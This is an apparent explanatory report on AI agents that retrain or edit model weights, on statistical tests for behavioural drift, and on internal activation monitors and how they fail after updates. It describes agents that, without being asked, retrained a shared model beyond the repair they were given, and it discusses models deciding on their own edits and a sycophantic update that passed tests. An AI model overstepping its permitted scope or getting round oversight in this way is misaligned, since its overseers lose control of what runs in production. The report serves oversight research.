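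Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear way to fix the problem. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. According to Irregular's summary, which includes no success rate, agents were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment shows that an agent can complete such an update without being asked, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed in a real company.

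Retraining was a reasonable engineering idea, since the model had never seen kelp and the instruction specified only the result. But permission to repair one application had allowed changes to every service that used the model. A test on kelp queries could confirm the repair without showing how the other services had been affected. Irregular also showed that a retrained model could retain sensitive information and reproduce it later, and that retraining could remove a learned refusal. In both cases the change affected everything that ran on the shared model.

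### Can models usefully edit weights?

Irregular's agent used ordinary training tools. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a group at MIT trained a model to write "self-edits", which consist of training data and settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a fixed procedure then uses these to update the weights. The model chooses what to learn from but cannot change the update procedure or the test. It wrote five self-edits for each of eight visual puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it had learned to write them and 0% without any adaptation. The researchers had selected puzzles that the small model could solve with suitable training, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

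In November 2026, several news outlets covered *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could edit another model's weights directly, without training. According to iXBT's *Like gene editing for neural networks* (November 2026), Astra examined Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it reached the length limit for an answer, and changed 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights. The small model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

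Most of the gain probably came from letting the model finish its answers. When Astra tried to improve another small model, one that rarely repeated itself, the maths score did not rise significantly. Astra was also editing other models, not itself, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that they were thousands of times smaller than Astra. It quotes Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the project, who thinks Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

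The best evidence on self-editing comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that The Rio Times reported on. The researchers let Qwen3.5 models test edits to their own weights on practice problems. In the main experiment, the software also tested each edit once on reserved problems that the model could not read or use, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit. Over eight sessions, the 27-billion-weight model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. Two of the three edits made it significantly more accurate on new problems, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. As in the Astra experiment, fewer answers ran out of space when the model made the larger gain. Each session started again from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other.

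Smaller models did much worse. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had no reserved test, a model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a loss. Testing on a handful of problems it could previously solve would have revealed the damage.

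The large model's repair of a deliberately damaged copy of itself shows a less obvious weakness in self-chosen tests. The damaged copy solved none of the new problems. The model found and corrected the faulty weight matrix, but also altered 19 healthy ones. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Applying only the correction to the faulty matrix gave 55.0%. The model had compared its repair with a copy that solved nothing, so even a repair with harmful side effects looked like a success.

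### Separating change from approval

In Irregular's experiment, agents were more likely to propose retraining a model when they had access to weights and training tools. This is a good, though indirect, reason to separate the authority to repair software from the authority to change a model. A coding agent could edit the application and request a new model, but only a separate service could deploy one. Restricting deployment matters more than removing the training tools, because an agent with broad access might train a copy elsewhere and redirect the application to it. Irregular did not report testing the full separation.

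Researchers have tried tests outside the system's control, but only on a small scale. The clearest example is the set of reserved problems in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. All three submitted edits produced models at least as good as the original, but the researchers changed other parts of the procedure when they added the reserved test, so its contribution is unclear. They also left the files containing the original weights accessible and only checked afterwards that the model's code had not opened them. Blocking access would be safer for a system that may exploit shortcuts.

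In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a record of every version helped researchers discover the missing log markers. The record needs to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. When an agent changes its weights, developers should also save each checkpoint, because a short program that changes 131,072 numbers may be easy to read while its effect on refusals remains unknown. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a design that keeps the base model frozen, numbers each version of the surrounding software and puts control of the update loop in a separate layer.

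Independent release approval has the least evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues did not release their agents for real work. Irregular recommends controls on how people evaluate and approve a changed model. Fan and colleagues say that a person should confirm every self-modified model after tests of both safety and performance, but in their sessions the model made the final decision. None of these studies tested whether an independent reviewer would stop a harmful update. A reviewer who saw only the 9-billion-weight model's own tests might well have approved its edit, so reviewers would need separate tests that also cover every other service that uses the model.

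## Measuring drift against a fixed reference

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs, measured against an earlier state. A reviewer who tests a changed model therefore needs to know how the earlier model did on the same tests. This requires the developer to store a reference version, or baseline, that still runs. For an agent, the baseline includes the weights, memory, tools, workflow and settings such as how long the model may reason. The developer also needs a test set that is kept out of the training data and hidden from the people who train the model. Someone also has to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

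### Changed inputs and changed behaviour

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. If children start using it, its inputs have drifted but the model is the same, so a fixed test on adult recordings would not detect the change. If the developer instead retrains the model and it gets worse at understanding adults, its behaviour has drifted, which a monitor that checks who is speaking would not detect.

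In live use, a change in the model can look like a change in its inputs. Suppose a chatbot refuses more requests this month than last month. The model may have become more cautious, or users may be asking for more dangerous things. The developer can separate these explanations by running both the stored reference and the current version on this month's requests. If both refuse more often than the reference did last month, the inputs have probably changed. If only the current version does, the model has changed.

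### How many prompts reveal a 3-point fall?

Suppose the reference refuses 95% of harmful requests and the current version refuses 92%, each measured on 500 independent prompts. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.92 × 0.08/500) ≈ 0.0156

or 1.56 percentage points. Dividing the 3-point difference by this gives z ≈ 1.9, just short of the 1.96 needed at the usual 5% threshold. With 2,000 prompts per version, the standard error halves to 0.78 points and z is about 3.9, which is very unlikely to be chance.

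The result with 500 prompts doesn't show that the model is unchanged. If the true refusal rate had fallen by 3 points, a test of this size would detect the drop only about half the time. The prompts also have to be independent. Six paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so they provide less information than six separate questions.

Suppose a system updates every day and loses 0.1 points each time. The developer would need about 745,000 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting one day's loss. If the developer instead compares each version with a fixed reference, the losses add up to 3 points after a month, and 2,000 prompts are enough to detect them.

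Daily testing at the 5% threshold would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, even if the system never changed. The developer could divide the 5% equally among 365 tests, which raises the required z to about 3.8. A 3-point fall measured with 2,000 prompts would then trigger the alarm on any given day only about half the time, though later tests could still detect a lasting fall. Testing the reference on more prompts than the daily versions also makes sense, because an error in its score affects every later comparison.

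### Calibrating a test with known amounts of harmful training

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied this kind of error analysis to two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He wrote 30 questions on self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or access its task doesn't need, and 30 on whether it accepts shutdown or modification by its operator. Each question had six paraphrases. He also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A larger language model labelled each answer as aligned or not.

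Kaplan measured the noise by having every model version answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The noise was typically about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on oversight and none of 40 on harmful requests. This is consistent with the expected false alarm rate of 5%, but 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Two false alarms in 40 fit a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

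Most of the noise came from the tested models. When the labelling model scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better labelling model.

These comparisons did not account for variation between servers. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen on two different servers, its self-interest score differed by 2.8 points and the interval excluded zero. This false alarm is not counted in the 2 in 40. The difference almost disappeared when he left out answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. An assessor should still rerun the reference alongside each new version, on the same server, instead of relying on a score from months earlier.

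Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, after replacing a known share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in self-interest scores compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The last column shows an internal reading for power-seeking as a share of its full shift.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
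|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but the same weights gave much worse results with reasoning off. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful answers, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5, possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a model that passed with reasoning on could fail after such a change even though its weights stayed the same.

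### The smallest change the test could find

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the refusal example above, that is 4.4 points with 500 prompts and 2.2 with 2,000. His self-interest test could detect a change of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, because nearly all of the model's answers were aligned and so varied little. The minimum was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. With the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

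One of the smallest declines he detected was about 4 points, in the model with 75% harmful training and up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. He could not distinguish the 4.7-point fall in the table's first row from noise. Changes in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. Behaviour that no question covers can change unnoticed, as happened when a sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests.

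Kaplan studied two small models, induced the drift deliberately, and did only one training run for most proportions of harmful data. He also chose the questions and decided which answers counted as aligned. The questions looked like tests, so they could fail to detect drift in a model that behaves differently when tested. In these experiments, though, the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others.

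Kaplan used models fine-tuned only on correct advice as the reference, to isolate the effect of harmful data. But these models' refusal rates on harmful requests were already lower than those of the unmodified models, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off, and his comparison leaves out that loss. Testing whether a deployed model is still as safe as the assessed one requires using the assessed model as the reference.

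### The Navy's framework for a model that keeps learning

Kaplan measured drift but didn't decide what to do about it. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) connects measurements to decisions about updates. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues work at a US Naval Air Warfare Center and designed their framework for software that tracks activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships.

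The framework uses several small image classifiers, each with two sets of weights. The active set learns from incoming images, while the reserved set stays fixed until a replacement passes three checks:

- A human supervisor approves it, unless the operators have switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The reserved weights no longer meet those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have chosen to maximise performance.

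Before any learning, a separate network tries to reconstruct each incoming image. It has learned to reconstruct only images like the original training data, so a large error suggests that the inputs have drifted. During operation and after learning, a monitor uses a stored test set to check for catastrophic forgetting. It also tracks how confident the classifiers are, because live images are unlabelled. The monitor can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

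Goodman and colleagues tested how input drift affects a classifier's accuracy, using small images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees got every answer right at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% right at 90 to 120 degrees. Input drift should therefore prompt a test of the model, but the first result shows that drift alone does not prove a loss of performance.

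In the next experiments, the digits rotated further as the system ran. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the rotation was slow but made little difference when it was fast. The paper describes the fast rotation as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20 degrees, so it is unclear exactly how they differed. Each result averages only three runs. In the slow test, the monitor correctly raised an alarm when versions with little or no updating became unreliable.

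Confidence was correlated with accuracy in these tests, but it could mislead a system that learns from its own answers. If the classifier confidently labels an upside-down 6 as a 9 and adds it to the training data, later versions may become even more confident about the same mistake. Goodman and colleagues did not test two further components, one to predict future failures and one to certify the system for a future period.

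### Which evidence survives retraining?

The Navy's framework covers whether to install new weights, but a developer also has to decide how much of the earlier assessment still applies to them. Picardi and colleagues at the University of York propose "transfer assurance" for this second decision. They start from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Strictly, retraining produces a new model that needs a new safety case, but they want to keep the parts of the old one that the change does not affect.

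The developer first goes through the safety case and builds monitors for its assumptions. For the speech recogniser, one monitor would check whether the speaker is an adult. For a self-driving car, the safety case might assume that the car rarely misreads speed limit signs. A monitor could check each reading against the car's location, since a reading of 30 mph on a British motorway is probably wrong.

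When a monitor detects a change, people assess its effect and write a change impact report. They may not need to retrain the model, since the developer could, for example, restrict the speech recogniser to adults. If the developer retrains it on children's voices instead, the evidence that the old recordings were labelled correctly still holds, but the new recordings need their own checks and the safety requirements have to cover children. The developer must also repeat the tests on adults, because even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably.

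Picardi and colleagues suggest freezing parts of the model during retraining to reduce this work. Freezing can preserve evidence about how the developer built those parts, but that evidence is weaker support for claims about the whole system, as the example of fine-tuning with small added components showed. Their proposal covers only retraining away from live use. They report no experiment and say they do not yet have a strategy for assuring part of an incrementally trained model.

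### When to replace the reference

A fixed reference exposes slow change but becomes less useful over time. The tests may no longer resemble what users ask, and the software needed to run the old version may stop working. A system that has improved can also lose those gains and still pass a comparison with the original, as in the study of approval policies.

A reference that moves with every update stays relevant but can hide a slow decline, as with bio-creep. Re-baselining should therefore mean fully assessing a new version before making it the reference. This makes sense when the system gets a new purpose, new users or new abilities that the old tests do not cover, or when a monitor based on the safety case shows that an important assumption no longer holds. Frequent drift alarms are a reason to investigate, but replacing the reference just to stop them would defeat their purpose.

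The new reference should meet fixed safety limits and compare well with its predecessor. Running both versions on the old and new tests would show whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from the questions. The developer should keep the old reference where possible, because an occasional comparison with the first version can reveal changes hidden by repeated re-baselining.

### How a test set wears out

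The test set also becomes less reliable over time, especially if developers use its results to choose the next update. Suppose a model fails 40 of 500 prompts, a failure rate of 8%. The developers examine the failures and train the model to refuse those 40 prompts. If the training affects nothing else, the test score rises to 100%, while the failure rate on other prompts stays at 8%. The same thing happens more gradually when developers see only the scores, which is why Feng, Pennello and colleagues told developers only whether each update passed.

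Developers can avoid this by collecting new tests, but that is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of test cases needed for T successive versions, with a fresh test set for each, as

T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the permitted error in each score and δ is the chance that any score exceeds it. For 365 daily versions, an error of 3 points and δ = 5%, this comes to about 1.9 million prompts. If test results never influenced later versions, one set of about 5,300 would be enough for the whole year.

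Reusing one test set can work better than these figures suggest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new versions of three standard image tests after years of reuse. Scores generally fell on two of the new versions, but the researchers found little or no sign that reuse was responsible, and newer models still did better than older ones. However, these tests were large, and the ImageNet test set contained 50,000 images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

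Reusing a safety test can weaken the statistical guarantee behind its results, and small tests have less protection against this. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that in the worst case the guarantee becomes worthless once the test has been used as many times as it has items. A 500-prompt test used once a day would reach that point in about 16 months. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method for safely checking many successive models on the same data, and related methods add random noise to the reported results.

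### Do internal readings give an earlier warning?

Developers with access to a model's internals can look for drift without asking it test questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They found directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. For each trait, they calculated

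drift = (h − h₀) · d

where h is the average activation of the current model on 115 neutral prompts, h₀ is the original model's average, and d is the trait's direction. A second model used the seven results to predict how often the trained model would give misaligned answers.

This monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. It rarely gave an earlier warning than a behavioural test. Of 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the misaligned behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Its main advantage was that it needed fewer resources, so a developer could use it on every checkpoint and run behavioural tests only on those it flagged.

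In Kaplan's results, Qwen's internal reading had moved by 20% at a harmful share of 25%, while its answers with reasoning on showed no change until the share reached 90%. With reasoning off, however, its behaviour closely tracked the reading, so a suitable behavioural test revealed much of the same drift. The reading also responded to harmless training. Training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards, so any shift in the reading needs to be compared with the shift that harmless training produces.

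*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that internal changes reveal harmful fine-tuning data when it makes up only 1% of the dataset, while an output-based method needs 7.5%. The models were very small, with 0.5 to 2 billion weights, and the output test used only 30 prompts, so a harm rate of 1% would usually appear as zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect. Both results concern harmful training data, which a developer might detect before the model becomes measurably less safe.

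Internal monitors can stop working after a model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect things such as harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the classifiers' accuracy fell substantially in 43% to 54% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% after the developer stored the weights or activations less precisely to reduce computing costs. In a further test, adjusting for the shift in activations repaired all 111 relevant cases without new labelled data.

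A monitor's alarm threshold can fail even when its accuracy seems stable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that the worst ordinary update raised the share of harmless prompts that set off an alarm from 1.01% to 15.12%. The monitor's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem.

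Nghiem and colleagues found that a monitor calibrated on a safe starting model failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and that recalibration did not make it comparably reliable. If a developer re-baselined by unknowingly choosing a misaligned version as the new reference, the internal monitor could fail along with the behavioural comparison.
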